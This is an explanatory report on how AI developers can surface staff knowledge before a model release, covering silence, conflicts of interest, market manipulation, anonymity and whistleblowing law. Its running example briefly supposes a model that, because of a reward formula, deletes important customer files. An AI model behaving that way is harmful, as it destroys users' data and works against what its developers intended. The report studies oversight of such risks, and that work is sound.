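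The two rounds also help the organisers detect complementary facts. When people simply compromise, their second answers usually fall within the range of the first. If everyone first says about 7% and then moves to 60%, a combination of facts has probably changed their minds, and the organisers should ask which facts those were. A persuasive but mistaken colleague could have the same effect, so the organisers should check the reasoning before they trust the number.

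**Naming a presenter for each group's facts.** If the company holds a meeting, everyone should know beforehand who is responsible for which evidence. In 1995 Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum reported an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery. Groups brought up more of their unshared clues when all the members knew who had extra information about which suspect. Privately telling each person that they had special information did not have this effect. The agenda should therefore name Farah as the presenter of the incident log, so that her colleagues expect to hear something new from her.

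The presenters should start with what others are unlikely to know and leave out the evaluation summary everyone has read. In a 2003 experiment by Lyn Van Swol and colleagues, groups were more likely to switch from a worse option to a better one when members did not repeat shared information.

A company could also appoint a devil's advocate to attack the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. The technique seems better suited to testing a conclusion than to finding a fact that nobody has mentioned.

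**Tracing the path to a harm.** Safety engineers often begin with an accident and work backwards through the conditions it requires. The data loss happens only if the model deletes an important file, the customer has no backup, and no confirmation step stops the deletion. For each condition, the organisers write down someone who knows whether it holds. They list Ana for the first and Goran for the second. If nobody can name a person for the third, the company has found a gap in its knowledge.

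It also helps to ask, for each odd fact, what else stops working when it happens. GM had considered that drivers lose power assistance when a moving car stalls, and in 2004 it gave the regulator a demonstration intended to show that such a stall was not a safety issue, Electronic Design reports. A complete list of what switches off when the ignition is in "accessory" would also have included the airbags.

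People can trace only the paths they imagine. The GM committee had the right mix of specialists and still missed this path. A written list of conditions is harder to skip than a general expectation that experts will notice, but no list is likely to cover every path.

**Asking about each fact separately.** Once someone suspects a combination, the organisers can open one question on each part. They ask whether the late change made the model delete files, whether a large customer will run it without backups, and how likely an incident is if both are true. In the example the answers combine as

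probability of incident = 0.01 + 0.59 × P(deletes files) × P(no backups).

If the first two questions each reach 95%, the result is 54%. The formula assumes the two facts are independent. If they might not be, a question about whether both are true should replace the product.

Asking about each fact separately solves most of the market's problems. Ana alone can answer the question about deleted files, so she has little to gain by waiting for Goran. The log formats are no longer a problem, because each team states which one it uses. The questions also resolve quickly, because the company can check a configuration or call a customer before the release, whereas the incident might take a month to happen. But someone has to think of the combination before anyone can write the questions, so the list of facts should come first.

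### One reader with access to everything

A company could avoid much of this by giving one person, or one AI system, everything that every team knows. The best evidence for doing so with AI comes from tests of language models on hidden-profile tasks. In 2025 Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models on it. Groups in which each model held only part of the information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model given all the information.

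The groups of models failed much as human groups do. Their members settled early on what they all knew and did not ask what the others might have left unsaid. Larger groups did worse, and changing the prompts did not remove the problem. These models are now well behind the frontier, so current ones may do better. Still, a developer that gives each team its own AI assistant and lets the assistants confer should not assume that the assistants will combine what the teams know.

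The comparison favours a single reader, but its material was easier than a release file because each task had a known best answer and a short list of relevant facts. If seven teams submit 40 facts, there are 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. A model can check every pair in an afternoon, which no committee would do. But if it wrongly flags 5% of the pairs, people will have to examine 39 false alarms and may stop before they reach the real risk.

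Confidentiality is the main argument against a single reader. AI companies keep some work secret even from their own staff, and a file that combines training methods, security weaknesses and customers' plans would be valuable to a thief. Teams may also write less if they know their most sensitive facts will end up in one place.

Teams can reduce much of the danger by sharing what a fact implies for other teams and leaving out how it came about. Goran needs to know that the model sometimes deletes files, but he doesn't need the reward formula that caused it. The GM engineers who worked on stalls needed one sentence about airbags and didn't need the design drawings. This won't always work, because the team that writes the sentence has to guess which implications matter to other teams, and GM's engineers guessed wrong for years.

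A reasonable compromise is to let a small review group, or a model running on a secured system, read the full material and return only the names of people who should talk to each other. The model up for release should not do this job. For the data loss, Ana and Goran would get a request to compare notes on file deletion and backups, and nobody else would need to see either team's documents.

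## Staff with reasons to stay silent, mislead or change the outcome

Ana and Goran can compare notes only if each is willing to write down what they know. In a real company, Ana may worry about annoying her manager, Goran may own shares that will rise if the launch goes ahead, and the person who grades incidents may have bet on how many will count as serious. These motives distort the answers in different ways, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

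### Why people stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they considered important with their boss. The table shows their reasons, and many people gave more than one.

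| Reason for staying silent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Their own low rank or lack of experience | 32.5% |
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organisation that was closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| Losing their job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
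| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

A promise not to punish anyone for speaking up removes only some of the reasons to stay silent. Someone can keep their job and still lose the goodwill of colleagues they need every day. Some people also stay silent out of loyalty. One man said nothing because his predecessor was about to retire and he didn't want to make him look bad.

The respondents were volunteers from part-time management classes at one university, so the percentages may not apply to engineers at an AI company. Rank matters in other settings too. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three later studies, one of them a laboratory experiment, which found that people who feel powerless tend to withhold concerns. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much weaker when people thought their supervisor was open to input.

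Staff at AI companies have described similar fears. In 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees called in an open letter for better protection for people who raise concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said several current employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation (Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, 2024). Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote a report for the US State Department, said many of the lab employees he spoke to expected to lose their say in later decisions if they voiced criticism publicly (TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

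More people spoke openly in 2026. In February some experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies quit in protest or went public with their concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

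Pachocki runs his company's research and Coxon was about to leave, so neither had as much to fear from a manager as a junior tester does. More than two dozen people later talked to Axios anonymously about unreleased models. Several worried that their leaders would put growth ahead of safety, although an Anthropic spokesperson said the company could delay or withhold a release even at a commercial cost (NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*). Some felt that executives did not grasp how severe the risks were (Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*), and staff who believe that have little reason to fill in a survey carefully.

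Staff who stay silent look the same in the results as staff who have nothing to report. Silence can also spread among staff. Of the 34 people in the interview study who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that if it does, four colleagues have noticed it. Each has a 70% chance of staying silent about it (these numbers are invented). If they decide independently, there is a 24% chance that all four stay silent, so hearing nothing lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 2.6%. If they influence one another so that either all of them speak or none does, hearing nothing lowers it only to 7.2%. In that case, an organiser who treats four blank forms as independent evidence will be far too confident that the model has no serious flaw.

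In a large company, the organisers can measure how much fear keeps staff silent by giving a randomly chosen half of them a form with their name on it and the other half an anonymous one. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second report a serious concern, many staff are probably withholding concerns out of fear when they can be identified. With only 16 respondents, the difference would have to be very large to rule out chance, and it would be better to ask people privately what would stop a colleague from speaking up.

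Asking everyone the same direct question also helps, because a person who answers it is doing what the company asked and is less likely to look like a troublemaker. Direct managers shouldn't see individual answers. To convince staff who think nothing will change, the company needs to show what it did with the previous survey, including which concerns it rejected and why.

### When staff have a stake in the launch

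An employee can also answer every question and still give a misleading probability. Shares, launch bonuses and pride in a team's work make employees more comfortable giving a low estimate of risk, and often they don't intend to deceive anyone. Optimism in Google's prediction market was strongest among people betting on their own projects.

Staff can have a large financial reason to stay silent. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million of OpenAI shares, or 85% of his family's wealth, when he left the company and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI has since removed the policy that put his shares at risk.

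Suppose Ben, who helped train the model, has shares worth the same amount and thinks a delayed launch would cut their value by 1%, or $20,000. He knows something that should raise the price of a contract on failing the security test, but if he trades on it, the chance of a delay will rise by one percentage point. An honest trade then costs him

0.01 × $20,000 = $200

on average. Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 a quarter for each active trader, so he would lose more on this one trade than he could expect to win all quarter.

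Raising the prize enough to outweigh this is expensive. In the earlier example, correcting the price from 10% to 25% was worth an expected 9.2 points. To offset $200, each point would have to be worth about $22, and the organiser could lose up to $5,000 on the contract. If the trade raised the chance of a delay by ten percentage points, the maximum loss would be $50,000. These amounts are for Ben alone, and the executives above him may hold shares worth much more than his.

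Asking more staff won't average out the bias if they all own shares in the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites evidence that groups become more dishonest when they share a reward, and suggests that a model's deployment or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.

Owning shares doesn't always give staff a reason to favour a launch, since a disaster could destroy the shares' value. But a launch bonus arrives within weeks, while a serious harm might take years to appear, and by then the employee may have sold their shares or left.

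The organisers can check whether incentives bias staff's risk estimates by comparing people who have seen the same evidence. If four engineers with a launch bonus put a risk at 3% to 5% and two colleagues with no such bonus put it at 15%, the evidence alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Comparing both groups' earlier estimates with what happened is a better test, because it shows which group was closer to the truth.

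Staff with a stake in the launch often know the most, so the company shouldn't exclude them all. It can ask them for facts, which others can check, and have people who gain less from the launch estimate the probabilities. An employee's account of a late training change is useful even if their forecast isn't. The company can also stop paying bonuses that depend on the launch date to anyone whose evidence the decision relies on.

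### Manipulating the price

Ben's silence leaves the price where it was. A manager who wanted the launch badly enough could go further and push it down.

The usual reply is that manipulators lose money to people who know better, which gives those people a reason to correct the price. In the market on the security test, suppose the price is correctly set at 25%. With b = 100, a manager who pushes it down to 5% has to stake 160.9 points and expects to lose 22.5. Farah can then push it back by staking 23.6 points, and expects to gain 22.5. Because raising a low price takes so many fewer points than lowering it, she could outlast several managers who each started with the same allowance as hers.

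In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested whether traders with a reason to distort a market's prices could make them less accurate. People traded an asset whose value was uncertain, and the researchers gave some of them an extra reward for a high price. Those traders made higher offers, but the others allowed for this by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and prices were no less accurate. However, the distortion was easier to allow for because all the manipulators wanted a high price.

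Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate. In their mathematical model, other traders allow for the price they expect the manipulator to aim for, so only the unpredictable part of the manipulation affects the price. That part creates pricing errors that informed traders can profit from, so traders put more effort into finding out the truth.

The argument holds only if some traders can find out the truth. In a company, Farah may be the only person who has read the incident log. If she is on holiday when the manager trades, nobody can correct the price. If she is there, she may assume that the manager has heard about a fix and leave the price alone. If the manager trades a minute before the release committee looks at the price, the trade only has to go uncorrected for that minute. The argument fails most completely when nearly everyone with relevant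 evidence also wants the launch, because then nobody is keen to win the manager's points by trading against the manager.

Porter later found limits to this reassuring result. In 2013 he, Cary Deck and Shengle Lin reported that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could destroy another laboratory market's value as a forecast and mislead people who relied on it. The difference between the two results probably has more to do with how much the manipulators had to spend and gain than with how traders behave. In that respect, a launch worth billions of dollars is closer to the second experiment.

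Yiling Chen, Xi Alice Gao and colleagues studied what happens when the final price in a market affects what a trader gains outside it. In their model, a trader with such an interest goes first and another trader follows. If both know about the interest, the market can often still combine all their evidence. The first trader makes a costly trade that someone with worse evidence would not want to copy, so the second can work out what the first has seen. If the second trader is unsure whether the interest exists, and it might be large, they may not be able to work this out, and the final price can leave out some of the evidence.

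A company can easily use this result by showing each trader's interests next to their trades or, if the trades are anonymous, by publishing how many of the traders will receive a launch bonus. It can also have the committee use the average price over several days, which makes last-minute attempts to move the price much less effective. If someone who has never traded on such questions reverses the price with a large trade shortly before a decision, the company has good reason to talk to them.

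### Traders who can change the outcome

Some employees can bring about the outcomes they bet on. A tester could make a security test slightly easier, an engineer could put off fixing a bug, and a reviewer could decide that an incident isn't serious.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses an extreme case in which two people trade and then decide the result by voting. Suppose two reviewers vote on whether an incident was serious, and a contract pays the share of them who vote yes. Each has privately seen some evidence. The price opens at 50%, and the market uses the logarithmic rule with b = 100.

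1. One reviewer thinks the other has probably seen evidence that the incident was serious. She buys until the price reaches 80%.
2. The other reviewer can now do just as well by agreeing as by voting against her, so he pushes the price to 100%.
3. Both vote yes. She earns 47.0 points and he earns 22.3, which together are everything the organiser could lose.

The final price is exactly right, but he would have voted yes even if his evidence had suggested that the incident was harmless. An organiser who judged the market by its accuracy would think it had worked perfectly.

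This can happen even when the second reviewer is unlikely to trade. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, which uses the quadratic rule, a 5% chance that he will trade is enough for the first reviewer to choose a price that invites him to join in. If the chance is lower, her price is an honest forecast of the result, but she still votes to suit her bet.

Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo asked how a company could pay for forecasts without giving anyone a reason to cause the event it fears. The quadratic score described earlier doesn't have this property. Someone who reports an 80% chance of harm scores 0.96 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so they gain from the harm. The company can remove the incentive by adding one point to everybody's score whenever the harm does not occur:

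1 − (x − r)² + (1 − x).

The same person now gets 1.36 if nothing happens and still gets 0.96 if the harm occurs. The extra point doesn't depend on what the person reports, so reporting honestly is still the best choice. But the company has to pay it to every forecaster. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method with this kind of protection costs more than an unprotected one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people.

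Small prizes are the simpler protection, since hardly anyone would sabotage a test to win one. But only a large prize could outweigh Ben's shares. The company can't solve both problems by adjusting the prize, so it has to keep some people out of particular markets. Anyone who runs a test, grades its results or decides on the launch can give an estimate in the survey but shouldn't trade on that outcome. Someone with no position in the market should settle the contract, using rules written before trading begins.

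This kind of influence may show up as a change in behaviour near a threshold. If a contract pays when reviewers log more than five serious incidents, and they report exactly five for several weeks running, someone outside the team should regrade a sample.

### Hiding who said what

Anonymity addresses staff's fear of being identified, but its several forms have different weaknesses. In the table's example, Farah wants to report something she found in the incident log.

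| Method | Who might still identify her | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names from the form | Anyone who knows who has read the log, or who can see the survey software's records | The chance to ask follow-up questions |
| Using a trusted third party | The third party, and anyone who can make it disclose her name | Time, and any detail it removes |
| Adding random noise to the results | Whoever collected the answers before adding the noise | Most of the information in any one answer |

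Removing names protects staff least in a small team, because the content of a report can identify its author. If only Farah has read the incident log, her colleagues will know she wrote the report that mentions its third incident. Trades in a market can also identify someone. If the price jumps ten minutes after Farah opens the log, her colleagues can infer that she made the trade.

Companies can also try to identify who wrote an anonymous survey response. In February 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out which employees could have seen information that had leaked to the press. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies it describes to confirm its accounts. Still, any company with good access records could use a similar method on survey responses, so it should promise in writing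 not to try.

A trusted third party, such as an outside law firm or research group, can talk to an employee who knows about an incident and pass on what matters in different words. Rewording won't protect the employee if the fact itself identifies them. It may be safer for the third party to request several logs as part of a routine check and find the incident there. The decision-makers then get the original log, which is better evidence than the employee's summary, and don't learn who mentioned the incident.

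AIWI has invited staff at six leading AI developers to take a survey run from outside their companies. It advises them to use a personal device, makes every question optional and doesn't require them to name their employer. To exclude impostors, it controls access to the survey, includes questions only insiders should be able to answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete it. These checks make anonymity harder to protect, since the more information a survey collects about its respondents, the more it could reveal. AIWI does not appear to have published the results.

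Differential privacy, the most exact form of protection, mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about one person. A method is differentially private if changing one person's report changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

A simple example is a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In a common version, each person secretly flips a coin before answering whether they have seen evidence of a serious flaw. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. Otherwise, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has seen the evidence says yes 75% of the time and someone who hasn't says yes 25% of the time, so the factor is 3. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that Farah had seen evidence could raise that to at most 25% after reading her answer.

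With 16 respondents, however, the company can expect 4 yes answers if nobody has seen the evidence and 4.5 if only Farah has. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 1.7 in either direction, so the company can't tell from the count whether she has seen it. The method can estimate how widespread a concern is among thousands of people, but it is designed to hide individuals, so it can't identify the one person whose knowledge matters.

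*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) examines whether a market can keep participants' forecasts private, partly in response to the worry that employees avoid betting against their own team. It finds that this is possible in a single sealed round. Everyone submits a probability and a stake, and the organiser redistributes the stakes with some randomness, paying more accurate people more on average. Honest reports still maximise expected profit, and what the other participants observe reveals little about any one person's probability. But stronger privacy makes each person's payment depend less on their own report, which weakens the reward for accuracy.

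A market that stays open is much harder to protect. The market maker would have to add noise to its prices to hide individual trades, but traders could then profit by buying when the noise lowered a price and selling when it raised one. Cummings and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, a market maker with a limit on its losses can't keep a useful level of privacy as trading continues, because the factor e^ε has to grow faster than the number of trades. If that factor reached 100, the manager with a 10% suspicion about Farah could become 92% sure.

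The result applies to automated market makers of the kind recommended earlier for small companies. A developer whose staff are afraid should therefore collect sealed forecasts and publish only the combined result, even though people then can't learn from one another's trades. The organiser still sees the original forecasts, so the staff should trust whoever fills that role.

### When prices give away secrets

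Confidentiality also matters to the company, because a market price can reveal what its staff know. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of several leading developers. Ten days before it came out, a user of Manifold, a public prediction site that uses play money, opened a market on whether a prominent letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

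Traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed the price down to 10%. Then people who knew about the statement began to buy. The centre asked the market's creator to delete it, because an early leak could have disrupted its plans for the press. He sold his contracts and tried to make the market less visible, but this made other users more curious. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information and left the market open.

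The price wasn't a good forecast, because some of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply without attracting attention. People could tell from the market that something was coming, but most couldn't tell when. One experienced trader was 95% sure that insiders were involved but still bet against the right date.

Only play money was at stake there. In December 2025, four accounts on Polymarket, a public exchange, made a total of more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information reported suspicions that such accounts belong to insiders, but the winning bets don't prove it.

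Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI later banned employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets and dismissed one who broke the rule. Semafor contacted more than 100 firms, and few had explicit rules. According to Intelligize, the Google engineer whom US authorities charged that May allegedly used internal tools to see the company's "Year in Search" rankings before publication and made about $1.2 million from more than 20 contracts. The charges include fraud and money laundering.

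In an authorised internal market, unlike in these cases, the company asks for the information, pays for it and decides who sees the price. An employee who bets on a public exchange uses the company's information to take money from strangers, and competitors can learn from the price what the employee knows. Permission to bet in the internal market therefore does not allow staff to place the same bet elsewhere.

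Outside bets can also distort the internal forecast. An employee who stands to win $13,000 if a model comes out by Friday has a reason to hide a problem until then. A rule like OpenAI's, which bars only bets that use inside knowledge, may be too narrow to prevent this, because the bet creates a conflict of interest even if the employee had no inside knowledge when placing it. Intelligize describes broader rules at other companies, such as the gun maker Smith & Wesson, which bars employees from taking any betting position connected with the company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that people in sensitive roles disclose their accounts on betting sites.

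### Channels for concerns

Staff should report some concerns directly rather than through a forecast. If an employee discovers that the evaluation team tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company plans to release, they need to tell someone who can stop the launch and check the test, without having to express the concern as a probability.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to have an internal channel where staff can report concerns anonymously. It applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The channel must be open to staff who believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. The company must update the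 person who reported every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers or directors accused in a report must not receive it. The law also forbids retaliation and contracts that prevent such disclosures.

SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Farah probably qualifies, but Goran, who works with customers, probably doesn't. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have had trouble showing a risk of that size. The protections also don't cover contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before the law passed, raised the question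 of protecting them, which would improve accountability but require additional reporting channels.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It requires private companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. The directive lets each country decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, whereas California requires an anonymous route.

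None of these deadlines suits a release two weeks away, because a company could comply with either law and launch the model before its directors had read the report. Waiting for people to come forward in their own time won't work either. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined a sample of well-known whistleblowing cases from many industries. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which would usually be too late to affect a launch. Half went first to someone outside the organisation.

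Employees have some reason to be cautious, since 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in the same sample suffered retaliation. The sample includes only cases that became public and succeeded, so the rate for people who quietly report a problem to their company could be quite different.

Staff may not trust a whistleblowing policy just because it is written down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, concerns at OpenAI went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for speak-up culture because the policy the framework referred to guaranteed neither anonymity nor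 freedom from retaliation. OpenAI has updated its whistleblower policy, The Information reports, and Anthropic took similar steps earlier.

Unlike a survey average or a market price, a good reporting channel has to carry documents and details, so that someone can check whether Chen is right. It also has to get him an answer, protect him if his manager is angry, and work when only one person knows the fact, which is where peer prediction is weakest. Forty people who put a risk at 2% may outweigh Chen in an average, but their estimates are no reason to ignore his report that the wrong model was tested.

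The company should also require anyone who learns of a false test result, a concealed incident or a broken safety rule to report it at once, and not to trade on it until the people responsible for the release know. If Chen could buy contracts on a failed launch before telling anyone about the test, he would profit from keeping the test secret for as long as possible.

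## Using the results in the release decision

A prediction market can give Farah a reason to understate a risk even though she has no launch bonus and doesn't fear her manager. Suppose a contract pays 1 point if a new model causes a serious incident within 30 days of release. If the company never releases the model, the organiser cancels the trades and returns everyone's points. The price is 5%, and the release committee has announced that it will hold the model back if the price reaches 10%.

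Farah has read the incident log and puts the probability at 25%. If the release were certain to go ahead, moving the price to 25% would earn her 22.5 points on average (with the logarithmic rule and b = 100). But at 25% the committee stops the release, her trade is void and she earns nothing. She does better if she understates the risk and buys only until the price reaches 9.9%, because the release then goes ahead and she expects to gain 13.1 points.

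### Decision markets

In 1999 Hanson proposed that organisations choose between options by opening a market on each one. They would pick the option with the best forecast and void the trades on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee that traders in this design do best by being honest.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she reports this honestly, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company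 picks solar. She then expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, but the company makes the investment she believes is worse.

There is a remedy, which Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, worked out for markets with many traders. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each payment by that chance. If the company releases the model with probability d, Farah's expected payment is

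d × (1/d) × score = score.

Her trade may change d, but d cancels out, so she has no reason to steer the decision. Chen and colleagues also proved that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two people who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can give both of them a reason to be honest.

For a question about incidents after release, this means that the company must sometimes release a model it believes to be dangerous. It could make the chance very small, but the payments then become very large. If the company released the model against the forecast one time in a hundred, the organiser's possible loss on a contract could rise from 230 points to 23,000. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager would not choose at random even if the only risk were hiring the slower of two programmers, and they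 call doing so "simply not credible behavior". Releasing a dangerous model at random would be far worse, and the people it harmed would have had no say in the decision to do so.

A false promise to randomise wouldn't help either. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the decision rule, but they must trust that every option could be chosen. Few employees would believe that the developer might release a model everyone considers dangerous.

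The 2014 paper also describes a method without randomness, in which the decision-maker asks one expert for a recommendation and aligns the expert's reward with the result. However, a release decision needs evidence from several people, and their recommendations may differ.

### Questions that settle either way

A better solution is to pay for forecasts of something the company will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) has the decision-maker keep some evidence of her own and ask staff to forecast what it shows. Payments no longer depend on her decision, so she can always choose the best option. In simulations with two options, software agents whose individual signals were right two times in three learned to do about as well as a calculation that had all the evidence. The method assumes that everyone's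 evidence is separate and that whoever supplies the evidence used to settle the forecasts doesn't collude with the forecasters. Both assumptions are hard to meet in one company.

The nearest equivalent for a developer is a question about a later internal test, such as whether a red team (people paid to attack the model) will break the safeguards next week. The company has to promise to run the test even if it has already cancelled the release, or the void bets return. It also has to translate the price into a risk. Suppose the red team would succeed 70% of the time with a model that is going to cause an incident and 20% of the time with any other. If p is the risk of an incident, the price should be

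0.20 + 0.50p.

A price of 25% then implies a risk of 10%, and a price of 26% implies 12%, so any error in the price produces an error twice as large in the implied risk. The implied risk also depends on the 70% and 20%, which are guesses.

A limited rollout is closer to a full release. The company gives the model to a small share of users for a week, and contracts settle on what happens to those users. This suits common, reversible problems such as flattery. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a rollout of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of showing it. A rollout to trusted customers also excludes the people most likely to misuse the model. A limited rollout is still a release, so a high price on a catastrophic risk should stop the rollout as well as the full release.

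The company can also pay staff for how accurately they predict an independent panel's risk estimate. The panel can judge an unreleased model, and it must give its estimate whether or not the release goes ahead. It can settle questions that no test covers, but staff earn nothing for finding a problem that the panel misses. A developer should therefore use tests for the questions they cover and keep the panel for the overall risk.

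### When a warning justifies a delay

Suppose an incident would cost 200 units and a two-week delay to fix the model would cost 10 (all the figures here are invented). The delay saves

200 × (risk now − risk after the delay).

If the risk is 12% and the delay cuts it to 4%, the saving is 200 × 0.08 = 16 units. This is more than 10, so the company should wait. If the risk is 3% and the delay cuts it to 1%, the saving is only 4 units, so the company should release the model now.

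The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 5 percentage points. In both examples it removes two thirds of the risk, so it is worthwhile when the initial risk is above 7.5%. But if two weeks of delay would only lower a 12% risk to 10%, the delay isn't worthwhile. The company would then have to look for a better fix, restrict who can use the model or cancel the release.

A survey therefore has to ask for two probabilities, one for releasing on the planned date and one for releasing after a specific fix. The economist Jason Abaluck makes a similar point about regulation in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). A forecast of harm on the current path can show that someone should act, but working out which action would help requires a forecast for each alternative.

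The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it would bear only 60 of the 200 units itself and ignored the rest, the delay in the first example would save 4.8 units and the company would launch. The committee should record the estimated loss from an incident, including harm to outsiders, before it sees any forecasts. Otherwise someone who wants to launch could lower the 200-unit estimate until the calculation favors launching.

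Some harms don't belong in such a calculation. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, whatever the consequences of delay. A forecast can still help by estimating how likely the safeguards are to meet that standard.

### What the knowledge is worth

The same figures give an upper limit on what a company should spend on asking its staff. Suppose that before asking, it puts the risk at 6% and expects a delay to remove two thirds of it. The expected loss is 12 units if it releases now and 14 if it delays, with 10 from the delay itself and 4 from the remaining 2% risk, so without more information the company releases the model.

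Now suppose the staff's answers would reveal a risk of 12% in a third of such cases and 3% in the others, which still averages 6%. When the answer is 12%, the company delays and pays 18 units on average, where it would have paid 24. When it is 3%, the company releases and pays 6. The average cost is

(18 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 10,

or 2 units less than before. Gathering the knowledge is worth 2 units per release, and the method has to cost less than that. If the answers could only have been 5% or 7%, they would have been worth nothing, because the company would have released the model in either case.

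If one unit is $100,000, the staff's answers are worth $200,000. Having a hundred employees spend three hours each on them, at $150 an hour, would cost $45,000. But delaying the launch two weeks to wait for the answers would cost 10 units, or $1 million, which is five times what they are worth. The developer should therefore send out the questions while the evaluations are still running.

### Why managers at Google and Waymo did not use the forecasts

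Accurate forecasts are useful only if someone acts on them. Schwarz gives the fullest account of this problem. He tried to persuade managers to use his markets and says openly that he failed.

Waymo had about 1,000 people at the time. Its divisions had different access to safety data, and some defined the same measurements differently. Schwarz thought forecasts of how much each project would improve safety could help the company set priorities. He presented them to every senior manager who would take a meeting, but none backed the forecasting project. One vice president objected that the forecasts would spread restricted data. Waymo had become more secretive after it sued Uber in 2017 over technology that a former engineer had allegedly taken.

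Back at Google, Schwarz offered to use a prediction market to improve the forecasts behind purchases of computers, power and land for data centres. An error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the managers accepted that a market would be more accurate. But they had little to gain from accuracy and more to gain from forecasts that were transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other teams' systems. The existing process also settled which parts of the business would get scarce computing power, and a market price would have disrupted that arrangement.

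The contest on language models failed for a different reason. Its questions were about Google's own plans, but executives needed to know about competitors. Employees had the relevant knowledge. According to Schwarz, most of those who worked closely with these models were much less surprised by ChatGPT's success than management was.

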